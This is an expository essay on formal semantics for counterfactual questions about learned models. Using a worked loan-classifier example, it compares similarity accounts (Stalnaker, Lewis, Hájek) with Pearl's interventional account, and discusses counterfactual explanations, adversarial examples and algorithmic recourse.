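# Formal semantics for counterfactual questions about learned models

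## What a counterfactual question about a learned model asks

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been true if something had been different. Its "if" part is the antecedent and its "then" part is the consequent. People ask counterfactual questions about learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers (parameters) to data rather than from hand-written rules. A refused borrower may want to know what would have got the loan approved. An engineer may want to know whether a chatbot would have given the same advice to someone older. Such questions need a formal semantics, which defines the conditions under which an answer is true, because their wording often leaves those conditions open.

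A loan applicant has an income X of 40 and savings S of 25, both in thousands. A trained classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, approves an application when X + 2S is at least 100. This applicant scores 90, so the classifier refuses the application. In the world, savings depend on income according to S := 0.5X + U, where U stands for everything else that affects savings and equals 5 for this person. Would the classifier have approved the application had income been 45? The answer is no if savings stay at 25, which gives a score of 95, but yes if savings rise with income to 27.5, which gives a score of 100.

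Both answers have defenders. The "no" fits the definition of explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which supposes that some variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". The "yes" fits the argument of *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), which gives the example of a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of at least $225,000. With the balance held fixed, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000. But if people in the example save 30 percent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 adds $3,000 to the balance, and that is enough. Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that does not work at all. Karimi and colleagues describe a team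 that moves its rice paddy uphill to improve the predicted yield, but the lower temperature there cancels the gain.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that anyone who says "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, and that it is hard to say which facts belong on the list of assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) also includes a pair of examples from W. V. Quine. One says that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, and the other says he would have used catapults. The first sounds right in a conversation about Caesar's brutality, and the second in one about his choice of weapons. When people talk, context often settles which facts stay fixed without anyone noticing. A query to a credit-scoring system has no such context, so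 someone has to write those facts down.

### Models, worlds and causal models

A model's input is whatever it receives, such as a row of figures or a piece of text, and its output is whatever it returns. The loan classifier is deterministic, which means the same input always gives the same output. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are usually nondeterministic. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes a language model as a family of conditional probability distributions, P(Y | X), with one distribution over output texts Y for each prompt X.

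The model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The program then picks one token according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model behaves at least approximately like a function Y = f(X), while at any higher temperature two runs on the same prompt can differ. Beckers treats a change of such settings as, in effect, a change of model, so anyone asking what "the model" would have written has to specify the settings.

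Most of the formal answers come from two ideas outside machine learning, possible worlds and structural causal models. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. On the best-known philosophical account, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. A structural causal model describes less than a complete world. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, defines it as a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and a set of variables that the model explains, each with an equation that computes it from its direct causes and from background variables. The equations use the sign ":=" to show the direction of causation, so an equation that computes savings from income means that income determines savings and not the other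 way round. If no variable is among its own causes, the values of the background variables determine the values of all the others.

The loan example in this form has three equations:

- X := V, where V = 40
- S := 0.5X + U, where U = 5
- Y := "approve" if X + 2S ≥ 100, otherwise "refuse"

The first two lines describe a household and the third describes a piece of software. The "yes" comes from replacing the first line with X := 45 and keeping the other two. This replacement is called an intervention and written do(X = 45). In the general calculation, one works out the background values from the observed facts before intervening. The "no" comes from replacing two lines, do(X = 45, S = 25), so that savings no longer depend on income. The two answers can therefore share a causal model and even a theory of counterfactuals, but they differ over which variables the antecedent sets.

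Whoever builds a causal model stipulates the background facts on Goodman's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill whose flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The equations leave out oxygen, on the assumption that there is enough for the flame to burn. Working out how the grill would have performed in thinner air requires a different model. Similarly, if a loan model leaves out the applicant's rent, a different model is needed to work out how the decision would have changed with a different rent.

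### What the antecedent changes

Questions about learned models also differ in which part of the story they alter, and each part brings its own gap to fill.

| The antecedent changes | Example | What the question leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Had income been 45, would the classifier have approved? | Whether other features stay put or follow; for a sampled output, whether chance falls the same way |
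| The output | Had the classifier approved, what would have been different about the applicant? | Which of many sufficient differences to pick |
| An internal state | Had this value inside the network been zero, what would the model have written? | Whether the network ever produces such a value in ordinary use |
| The training data | Had this document been missing, would the model answer differently? | The starting parameters, the order of the data and other chance features of training |
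| The model's own action | Had the system declined the offer, what would have followed? | Whether a different action would be a sign of a different program |

Researchers have studied changes to the input the most. Beckers's causal model of a language model treats the whole prompt as a single variable with no causes, so there are no other input features that might change with it. But when the prompt describes a person, changing one detail still raises the question of whether to change others. For example, someone who edits the income in a written loan application must decide whether to edit the savings too.

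A counterfactual question can also start from an output and look for an input that would produce it. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, compare how two fields use the word "counterfactual". In causal inference, which estimates the effects of treatments and policies, the researcher picks the "if" and looks for the "then", whereas in explainable AI, which tries to make model outputs intelligible, the researcher picks the "then" (approval, say) and looks for an "if" that would have produced it. The loan classifier approves every combination of income and savings on or above the line X + 2S = 100, so the search needs another rule to choose among them.

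When a counterfactual's antecedent concerns a model's internal state, the input stays the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines the counterfactual output as the one the model would have produced under an intervention on the chosen internal variable, with all other external factors held fixed. Asking such a question requires access to the network's internals, which a borrower refused a loan does not have. Beckers separates counterfactuals about the prompt from those about the parameters and treats only the first kind. A question about removing a document from the training data differs from both, since it concerns the parameters that training would have produced without that document.

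Counterfactual questions about a model's own actions matter when the model is choosing what to do. According to causal decision theory, a rational agent picks the action that would most likely bring about good results if taken, so the theory needs counterfactuals about actions the agent may never take. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on counterfactuals cites Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted, as a reason to think there are rival definitions of expected utility.

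### The model and the world it describes

A counterfactual about a classifier describes what the classifier would have returned, not what would have happened to the person. Wachter and colleagues say their counterfactuals describe what a system "believes", in a sense borrowed from the theory of knowledge, and that such beliefs need not match reality. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. This trust would vanish if the birthday were different, but that doesn't mean birthdays affect honesty. Shmueli and colleagues draw the same distinction in hiring, between asking whether race affects the chance of an interview, which is a question about the world, and asking whether a given résumé would have passed the screening model if it had listed Python, which is a question about the model.

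The loan example shows that a question about a model's output can also depend on facts about the world. Both answers concern the classifier's output, but only the "yes" relies on a fact about how people save. Neither answer is about whether the applicant would have repaid, which is a separate question.

People do confuse these questions. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree and an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for instance that the system would have predicted a higher salary had Tom owned an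 office plant. The third group was more willing than either of the others to recommend acting on the factors to raise Tom's salary. The other two groups did not differ significantly. Yet the two groups that knew of the AI system did not differ significantly in how well they thought the factors predicted salary. The explanations seem to have changed participants' beliefs about what causes a higher salary, and not just about what correlates with it.

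The groups had only about thirty members each, and the invented explanations all pointed towards higher pay. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the confusion exists than of how large it is among real borrowers. In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn found that reminding participants that AI systems capture correlations, and not necessarily causes, weakened the effect.

### Truth conditions and methods

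Whether a counterfactual is true does not depend on the method used to find it. The nearest counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output. Once someone has chosen a measure of distance between inputs, this definition determines which changes qualify. Karimi and colleagues list several ways to search for one, including gradient methods, integer programming, solvers that guarantee how close the result is, and a heuristic that searches outward from the actual case in growing spheres. If such a heuristic returns a change that is not the smallest, its answer is wrong. If two people disagree because one measures distance in pounds and the other in percentiles, a better search method will not resolve their disagreement.

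Suppose someone asks a language model for its favourite colour, gets "Blue", and wonders what it would have replied to a question about food. The obvious approach is to ask about food now. Everyone agrees that this gives the right answer at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, Beckers defends the approach and others reject it. His defence does not rest on how easy it is to run the model again, since ease alone is no reason to accept the new reply as what would have happened on the earlier occasion. He argues that even when the probabilities are the same, a statement about the model's reply now differs in meaning from one about what it would have replied then, because the first describes what the model does and the second what it might have done.

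### Three tests for a semantics

A usable semantics should give a definite answer that someone can compute and that serves the asker's purpose.

A definite answer may be a probability, but a semantics is ruled out if it leaves a question with several incompatible answers or with none. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) gives an example with no answer. If a theory allows only background variables to be altered, and no permitted alteration makes the antecedent true, the probability of the consequent is undefined.

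Counterfactuals often cannot be computed because no causal model is available. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that such models are often unknown in practice, so people must estimate them from data or define them with experts' help. de Aguas and Jullum observe that much of explainable AI uses no causal model and searches directly among possible inputs. Some methods prohibit changes to features such as age, but without an explicit causal model, such constraints do not specify how changing one feature affects others.

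Counterfactual questions with similar grammar can serve different purposes. Wachter and colleagues name three for a person facing an automated decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what to change for a better result. A fourth is to help an agent choose an action. Von Kügelgen and colleagues hold that different semantics suit different reasoning tasks. De Aguas and Jullum match interventions to questions about what to do, and match keeping every equation while changing the background variables to diagnostic questions about which circumstances would have had to differ.

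The matter now has some practical weight in European law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile contract after an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an explanation good enough to let her contest the decision, and that a bare formula was not enough. The national court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The judgment does not specify what happens to the rest of the data when one item varies. A lender could therefore truthfully tell the loan applicant that an income of 50 would have been enough, if savings stayed fixed, or that 45 would have been enough, if savings changed with income.

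Both figures are definite, but the lender can compute 50 from the classifier alone, while 45 also requires the savings equation and this applicant's value of U, which a lender may well not have. The figure of 50 is better for contesting the refusal, because it isolates the weight the rule gives to income. The figure of 45 is better for planning to reapply, provided that neither the lender's rule nor the link between income and savings changes in the meantime.

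## The similarity view: the closest world in which the condition holds

One reason to leave savings at 25 when supposing a higher income is that the supposition does not mention savings, and people who suppose something should change no more than they have to. *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker, 1968) made this idea into a formal theory by extending F. P. Ramsey's suggestion about how people decide whether to believe a conditional. In the extended version, they add the antecedent to their beliefs, adjust the rest just enough to avoid contradiction, and then consider whether the consequent is true. To define when a conditional is true, rather than when to believe it, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world. "If A, then C" is true when C holds in a world where A holds and as little else as possible differs from the actual world.

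Formally, a selection function f takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns one world, f(A, w). The conditional is true at w if C is true at f(A, w), and false if C is false there. Stalnaker put four conditions on the function:

- A is true at f(A, w).
- f(A, w) is the "absurd world", where every statement is true, only if A is impossible.
- If A is already true at w, then f(A, w) = w.
- If B is true at f(B′, w) and B′ is true at f(B, w), then f(B, w) = f(B′, w).

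The third condition holds because no world resembles w more than w itself does. The fourth prevents one world from ranking ahead of another for one antecedent and behind it for a different one. Many rankings satisfy all four conditions, and Stalnaker left the choice among them to context. His theory therefore determines which arguments are valid, but it can't be used to evaluate the loan example until someone supplies a ranking.

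### One closest world or several

In David Lewis's account, from his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, "if A, then C" is true at a world w when some world where A and C both hold is more similar to w than any world where A holds without C (as set out in Hájek 2025, *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*). If A is impossible, the conditional is trivially true. The account does not assume that there is exactly one closest world.

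The two accounts differ when several worlds tie for closest. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would both have been French, or both Italian? On Lewis's account, neither answer is true, since the French and Italian worlds seem equally close. On Stalnaker's account, either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" must be true for any C. Stalnaker later treated ties as a kind of vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, his revised view allows several acceptable selection functions, and a conditional that is true on one and false on another is indeterminate.

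Lewis also worried that there might be no closest world. For example, no world is the closest one in which a one-inch line is longer than an inch, because for any length above an inch, a slightly smaller one that is still above an inch is closer to the actual length. Stalnaker replied that context usually sets a threshold below which differences don't matter. The problem hardly arises for a learned model, because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* point out that a closest world always exists when there are finitely many worlds.

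Both accounts allow "if A, then C" to be true while "if A and B, then C" is false. Stalnaker's example is a match that would light if someone struck it, but not if it had also soaked in water overnight. In the closest world where someone strikes the match, it is dry, as it actually is. In the closest world where it has also soaked overnight, it is wet and doesn't light. The loan classifier, which approves when income plus twice savings reaches 100, provides a similar example. It would have approved the application if savings had been 30, because the closest such application keeps income at 40 and scores 100. It would have refused if income had also been 30, because the score would have been 90.

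An older analysis, the strict conditional, requires C to hold in every relevant world where A holds. Those worlds include all the relevant ones where A and B both hold, so adding B to the antecedent can never make a true conditional false. Modern defenders reply that mentioning the soaking changes which worlds are relevant. They also point out that order matters. It sounds odd to say "if I had shirked my duty and you had too, harm would have ensued" and then "if I had shirked my duty, no harm would have ensued", although the reverse order is fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate as still open, but both camps can accept both statements about the loan.

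### Lewis's small miracle

Lewis first proposed that ordinary overall similarity ranks the worlds. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", which seems true. But a world where Nixon presses the button and a wire fails looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does, so the sentence would be false if overall similarity ranked the worlds.

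In 1979 Lewis responded with a ranking of what matters, in this order:

1. avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature;
2. making the region of space and time where the two worlds match exactly as big as possible;
3. avoiding small, local violations of law;
4. approximate similarity in particular facts, which counts for little or nothing.

If the laws of nature are deterministic, a world where Nixon presses the button without any violation of our laws must differ from ours at every earlier time. A closer world matches our history exactly until shortly before the press, when a "small miracle", perhaps a few extra neurons firing, starts his hand moving. After that the laws hold and the missiles launch. A second small miracle could break the wire and stop the launch, but the press would still leave traces, such as a fingerprint and Nixon's memory of it. The later history would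 then resemble ours only approximately, which doesn't justify another violation. Removing every trace would restore the exact match, but only by a large miracle.

On Lewis's ranking, the answer to the loan question is "yes" if savings depend on income in a lawlike way and the higher income came early enough to affect them. A small miracle raises income to 45, savings rise as a result, and the loan is approved. Holding savings at 25, as one lender does, would require a second violation of law and gain only an approximate match with the actual world. The simpler idea that a supposition should change as little as possible had seemed to favour "no".

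The ranking has its own counterexamples. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads, and the coin then comes up heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds true, but it is true only if the result of the toss stays fixed, and the toss happens after the two worlds diverge. Lewis knew that cases like this came out differently and said he wished he knew why.

### Closeness as an optimisation

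Wachter and colleagues measured closeness between inputs, not between whole worlds. Their search for a counterfactual keeps the trained model's parameters, or weights, fixed and adjusts the input. For an actual input x, a model f and a desired output y′, they look for the input x′ that solves

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and d is a distance between the two inputs. In practice, the method solves for x′, increases λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

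In the loan example, x is (40, 25), f is the score, and the target is 100. If d is the squared Euclidean distance, setting λ to 1 gives about (41.7, 28.3), which scores 98.3. Setting λ to 10 gives about (42.0, 28.9), which scores 99.8. As λ grows, the solution approaches (42, 29), where the score is exactly 100. Savings rise by twice as much as income because they count for twice as much in the score.

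Other distances give different answers. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, (42, 29) is 6 away, while raising savings alone by 5 gives (40, 30), which is only 5 away and is the nearest approved application. Wachter and colleagues recommend this sum, but they divide each change by how much that feature varies in the data, measured by the median absolute deviation (the median distance of people's values from the median value).

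| Distance | Nearest approved application (income, savings) |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | (42, 29) |
| Sum of absolute changes | (40, 30) |
| Weighted sum, if income varies three times as much as savings | (50, 25) |
| Weighted sum, if income varies twice as much as savings | Every point on the line from (40, 30) to (50, 25) |

The last row shows a tie, which Lewis and Stalnaker treat differently. "Had the classifier approved, income would have been above 40" is false on Lewis's account, because (40, 30) is among the closest approvals. On Stalnaker's later view, it is indeterminate.

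Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under the unweighted squared distance, this student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so a change of several grade points counted as small. Under the weighted sum, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

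For both black students among the five, the search also changed race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each explanation covers only some of the features that matter. In the loan example, the answer (40, 30) leaves income unchanged, even though the classifier uses income.

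### What the method offers, and whether it is a similarity semantics

An applicant who learns that savings of 30 would have been enough has a definite fact they can use without understanding the classifier. That helps because even the network for law students, tiny by current standards, has 941 weights. Checking the claim takes one query, which submits (40, 30) to see whether the classifier approves. A search can also run on queries alone, although Wachter and colleagues made theirs efficient by using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

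They also give a reason for holding other features fixed that does not depend on how people live. One use of an explanation is to find mistakes in the data, and they argue it is sensible to treat such mistakes as independent. If a clerk typed an income of 40 when the true figure was 50, correcting it does not change the savings figure, even if income and savings are closely linked in real life.

Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal explanation as a closest possible world, but they also compare their changes to Pearl's "mini-surgeries" on equations rather than to Lewis's miracles. The comparison to Pearl fits the statement "Had the application read (40, 30), the classifier would have approved." This statement specifies every input, so it describes an intervention on all the inputs at once, and distance has no bearing on whether it is true. The closest-world description fits "Had the classifier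 approved, the application would have read (40, 30)." This is a similarity conditional in Lewis's sense, with inputs in place of worlds, ranked by d. It is true if d is the sum of absolute changes and false if d is Euclidean distance. Similarity therefore determines which change to report, but not whether that change would have worked.

### Adversarial examples and impossible inputs

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The DeepFool method produces such examples by looking for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class. Wachter and colleagues concede that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name". Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and an invisible change to the pixels makes the label "dog". It is true that the model would have answered "dog" had the pixels been slightly different, and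 the change is as small as possible, but this explains almost nothing about why the label was "cat".

Their first reply is that most such attacks use unsuitable distances, which favour tiny changes to many variables over larger changes to a few. Changing the distance helps with a table of eight medical measurements but does not solve the problem for images, since one attack they cite changes a single pixel. Their second reply, that the altered images seem to lie just outside the set of real images, is more convincing. It implies that a search must look for an input that is possible as well as close. They conclude that more research on how to describe that set is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about images.

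Requiring the input to be possible still does not separate explanations from exploits. An applicant who borrows 5,000 from a relative for the day of the application reaches (40, 30), which is an ordinary application. The same true counterfactual can explain the refusal and show how to game the rule. The adversarial objection therefore leaves these counterfactuals true, but it shows that closeness alone cannot pick out the ones worth telling people.

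The search can also produce impossible inputs for tabular data. In the law school example, it at first gave race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data allowed only 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search separately for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives a general form for such repairs, in which the search minimises the cost of a change δ subject to three requirements: x + δ must fall in a different class, x + δ must be in a set P of plausible inputs, and δ must be in a set F of feasible changes. P might contain only inputs like those common in the training data, and F might exclude any reduction in age.

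These constraints remove the absurd answers, but someone has to choose P and F as well as the distance. They can also leave out facts about the individual. The application (42, 29) may resemble many in the data, but with an income of 42 this applicant's usual saving would produce only 26, so the other 3 would have to come from elsewhere. Karimi and colleagues' work on recourse addresses this by including the causal links in the search.

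### How much one instance explains

White and d'Avila Garcez make the more basic complaint that a counterfactual instance does not show how important each feature is, how its effect varies, or how features interact. In their example, a bank refuses Mr Jones a loan on an income of $32,000, and he learns that $35,000 would have been enough. This is compatible with a model that ignores his income until it reaches $35,000, and also with one that would have accepted $34,000 if he had enrolled on an MBA as well.

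They draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who argues that a causal explanation needs a generalisation that continues to hold when someone intervenes on the causes. On this view, an explanation of the loan refusal should include the rule that X + 2S must reach 100, because the pair (40, 30) alone would also fit a rule that ignored income and required savings of 30.

A real model's rule is usually too complicated to state, so White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's outputs on artificial cases near the actual one and reports counterfactuals alongside it. In one example, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's record to "married" raised the network's estimate to 0.57, while the equation gave 0.61. The user can see that the equation is off by 0.04 at that point.

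Wachter and colleagues had already argued that a local equation of this sort that is easy to understand may be inaccurate, or accurate only for a small range of inputs. Such approximations can also give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance, even when there is only one feature. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that their equations may be too complex for some readers and suggest different levels of explanation for a data scientist and a bank customer.

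To address the narrowness of a single instance, Wachter and colleagues propose offering several, found by starting the search from different random points and keeping the different solutions. But with the loan classifier and the squared Euclidean distance, every start leads to (42, 29), because the problem has only one minimum. Getting (40, 30) and (50, 25) as well requires other distances or a ban on changing one of the features. From those two answers, the applicant could infer that 5 of savings can replace 10 of income, which is most of the rule if the boundary between them is straight. A few such points may be enough for someone deciding what to do next, but White and d'Avila Garcez's complaint has more force when the aim is to understand the model.

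### Hájek's case against "most similar"

Hájek objects to the similarity theory itself, starting with the word "most" in "most similar". The theory's logical successes, including its treatment of the soaked match, do not depend on similarity. Ranking worlds by dissimilarity, beauty or smelliness would give the same verdicts on which of these arguments are valid. Those verdicts come from considering only the top-ranked worlds, and Hájek argues that this restriction also makes false counterfactuals come out true.

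On the similarity view, "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is true if Rome is easier for the speakers to get to, because the closest worlds are then all Rome worlds. But nearly everyone Hájek asked called it false. In defence of the similarity theory, *unspecific antecedents* treats the apparent entailment about each alternative, such as that we would be in Italy if we were in Baghdad, as an implicature, something that hearers infer but the sentence does not strictly mean. If that is right, the sentence could be true but misleading.

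Suppose that someone did not click their fingers at any time last year. Lewis's 1979 ranking implies that if they had clicked at some point that year, it would have been at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve, because a later click leaves a longer stretch of exact match with actual history. Hájek finds this absurdly specific, since the antecedent does not favour any moment over another.

Similarity can also conflict with probability. Suppose a traveller arrives a minute early for an appointment after a long journey. On the similarity view, if the traveller had got lost, they would have got lost very briefly and still arrived on time, because that world is closest to the actual one. This holds even if the only likely wrong turn causes a long delay. Chancy laws make the conflict worse. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, revised Lewis's ranking to deal with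 such laws. Hájek replies that if worlds with atypical outcomes are always further away, nothing atypical would ever have happened under any supposition.

Hájek proposes replacing similarity with conditional chance. "If A, then C" is true when the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly before A would have happened. This avoids favouring midnight, but it makes "If the cup had been released, it would have fallen" false, because there was a tiny chance that an updraft would lift the cup. Hájek accepts this and says that such sentences are approximately true. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb requires only a very high chance, which makes the sentence about the cup true, but the threshold then depends on context.

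The loan classifier is deterministic, so chance causes no trouble there, but vague antecedents do. If the application records savings to the penny, the closest application with higher savings has exactly one penny more, and the classifier refuses it. The counterfactual "if savings had been higher, the classifier would still have refused" is therefore true on the similarity view. An applicant who heard this might give up on saving, even though 5,000 more would have been enough. An antecedent that states the amount, such as "if savings had been 5,000 higher", avoids this problem.

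The same difficulty affects "Had the classifier approved, the application would have read (40, 30)". The classifier would have approved many different applications, and the word "approved" does not single out the nearest. Hájek's objections don't apply to "Had the application read (40, 30), the classifier would have approved", because it specifies the whole input and the classifier is deterministic.

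## The interventional view: change one mechanism and compute what follows

An antecedent such as "had income been 45" specifies only part of an application. A causal model can determine the rest without ranking worlds.

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines when a counterfactual is true by intervening on a causal model. The intervention do(X = x) turns a model M into the submodel Mₓ, in which X equals the constant x and every other equation stays the same. Given a list u of background values, the potential response Yₓ(u) is the value of Y that solves the submodel's equations. "Had X been x, Y would have been y" is true in the situation described by u when Yₓ(u) = y.

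### Abduction, action and prediction

Nobody observes the background values directly, so Pearl's procedure begins by inferring them. For the loan it runs as follows:

1. Abduction infers the background values from the facts. An income of 40 means that V = 40, and savings of 25 mean that U = 25 − 0.5 × 40 = 5.
2. Action replaces X := V with X := 45 and keeps the other two equations.
3. Prediction solves the new equations. Savings are 0.5 × 45 + 5 = 27.5, the score is 45 + 55 = 100, and the classifier approves.

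Abduction makes the answer specific to this applicant. Someone with U = 0 and an income of 45 would have savings of 22.5 and a score of 90, so the classifier would refuse them.

When the evidence leaves the background values uncertain, the answer is a probability. Suppose a researcher knows only that the classifier refused someone with an income of 40, and that U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20. The refusal means savings were below 30, so U was below 10. With an income of 45, the score would have been 90 + 2U, which reaches 100 when U is at least 5. The probability of approval is therefore one half.

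Setting a variable is different from learning its value. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which keeps the known fact that Kennedy was killed and adds information about Oswald. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Pearl analyzes that sentence by supposing that Oswald doesn't shoot and working out what follows, without assuming that Kennedy still dies. Similarly, a clerk who learns that the classifier approved the loan after all may infer that the applicant's income or savings were higher than the file shows. But do(Y = approve) overrides the classifier's equation and leaves income and savings as they were. An interventionist must therefore say that nothing about the applicant would have been different had the classifier approved the loan. People who ask what would have been different usually want the causes to vary, and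 backtracking counterfactuals allow this by keeping every equation and changing the background variables.

### Mechanisms in place of similarity

Pearl objects that similarity itself needs explaining. People agree quickly about sentences like the Oswald ones. If they do so by ranking worlds, they must share a ranking and store it compactly, perhaps as a causal model. In Fine's example of Nixon and the button, the antecedent requires a change only to the equation for the button. A wire failure would be a second, unrequired change, so the wire works and the missiles launch. Lewis reached the same conclusion, but he had to weigh small miracles against large ones.

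The two accounts differ over the bet that puzzled Lewis, where someone declines to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. In a causal model where betting has no effect on the toss, abduction records that the coin landed heads, action changes the bet, and prediction gives the result that the person would have won. The result of the toss stays fixed because the bet does not cause it, even though the toss comes after the bet.

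Similarity can still describe what an intervention does. Pearl showed that do(X = x) takes the probability of each world where X ≠ x and distributes it among the worlds with the same history where X = x, in proportion to their original probabilities. He regards the similarity ranking as an afterthought because it follows from the mechanisms.

The interventional view still requires judgement in choosing the equations. A modeller who leaves out the effect of income on savings will answer "no" to the loan question, and nothing in the definition of Yₓ(u) shows that this is wrong. The advantage is that people can investigate whether savings rise with income, whereas it is much less clear what evidence could show that one world is more similar to ours than another.

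The interventional view also gives no answer for some antecedents that the similarity view can handle. An intervention sets a variable to one value, so "had savings been higher" and "had we been in Rome or Baghdad" define no submodel. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, defends this with the example of diners who wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the town's other two restaurants. Drivers take 80 percent of customers to restaurant 1 and 10 percent each to restaurants 2 and 3. These percentages don't determine where the diners would have gone instead, so the model must also specify how the drivers would choose. An even split between restaurants 2 and 3 seems natural, but the percentages also fit a town where a tenth of the drivers always go to restaurant 3 and the rest choose restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and restaurant 2 otherwise. If those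 drivers avoided restaurant 1 and otherwise kept to their habits, nine in ten diners would end up at restaurant 2.

### Advice must count the effects of acting

The strongest application of the interventional view is algorithmic recourse, the steps by which a person can get an automated decision reversed. When income varies three times as much as savings, (50, 25) is the nearest approved application under the weighted distance. An applicant who therefore gets a raise of 10 will end up at (50, 30) instead, because the raise also increases savings. The score will be 110, and a raise of 5 would have been enough for approval.

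Karimi and colleagues prove a general version. Changing only the features that a nearest counterfactual explanation lists will, in general, produce the application it describes only if those features have no effect on any others. Otherwise the person must also block the side effects, for instance by spending the extra savings, and this may be costly or impossible. So Karimi and colleagues search among actions instead of inputs. They look for the cheapest set of interventions after which the classifier would approve, and use abduction, action and prediction to work out the features that would result. When each equation simply adds its background term, a feature that the person does not act on takes the value

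new value = old value + f(new causes) − f(old causes),

where f is the part of the equation that depends on the causes. For savings this gives 25 + 22.5 − 20 = 27.5.

If the causal model is right, the causal search never recommends an action that takes more effort than one taken from a nearest explanation, because that action is among its options. Karimi and colleagues measured the difference on German credit data. The classifier had rated a 32-year-old man a risky customer for a loan of $1,938 over 24 months. The ordinary search for a nearest explanation recommended waiting six years. The causal search recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This would take 42 percent less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, following the ordinary advice would take on average 39 percent more effort with a logistic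 regression classifier and 65 percent more with a decision tree.

Cost here means the size of each change divided by the feature's range, and the causal equations came from linear regressions. The experiment therefore measures how far the two searches differ inside one assumed model, not how much effort real borrowers would save.

Real actions also do not always work like do(X = x). Setting savings to 30 cuts their link to income, so a later raise would add nothing to them. Someone who borrows 5 from family and keeps saving changes the equation to S := 0.5X + U + 5, which Karimi and colleagues call an additive intervention. They also distinguish features that nobody can act on directly from features that cannot change. Nobody can act directly on a credit score, for example, but it may rise after a salary does. One action can also alter several features at once, as when a new job changes both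 income and length of employment.

### Saying what an explanation assumes

Correct causal advice can still mislead someone who doesn't know its assumptions. Suppose the lender says that an income of 45 would have been enough, and the applicant gets the raise but spends the 2.5 that would normally have gone into savings. The score is then 95, and the classifier refuses again.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, deals with this by making the assumptions part of the explanation. His counterfactual explanations list the actual and alternative values, the variables to hold at their actual values (the witness), and the variables that nobody may interfere with. In the loan example, if we treat U as a variable in its own right, an income of 40 rather than 45 explains the refusal provided that U stays at 5 and nobody interferes with savings. Savings can then rise with income, which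 they could not do if they were held at 25.

An accurate explanation of a model can be useless as advice. In Beckers's example, customers with more than $1 million in savings rent safety deposit boxes at the bank. A model that predicts the bank's decisions might learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. This could accurately explain the model's predictions, but renting a box would not change the bank's decision, which depends on income and savings.

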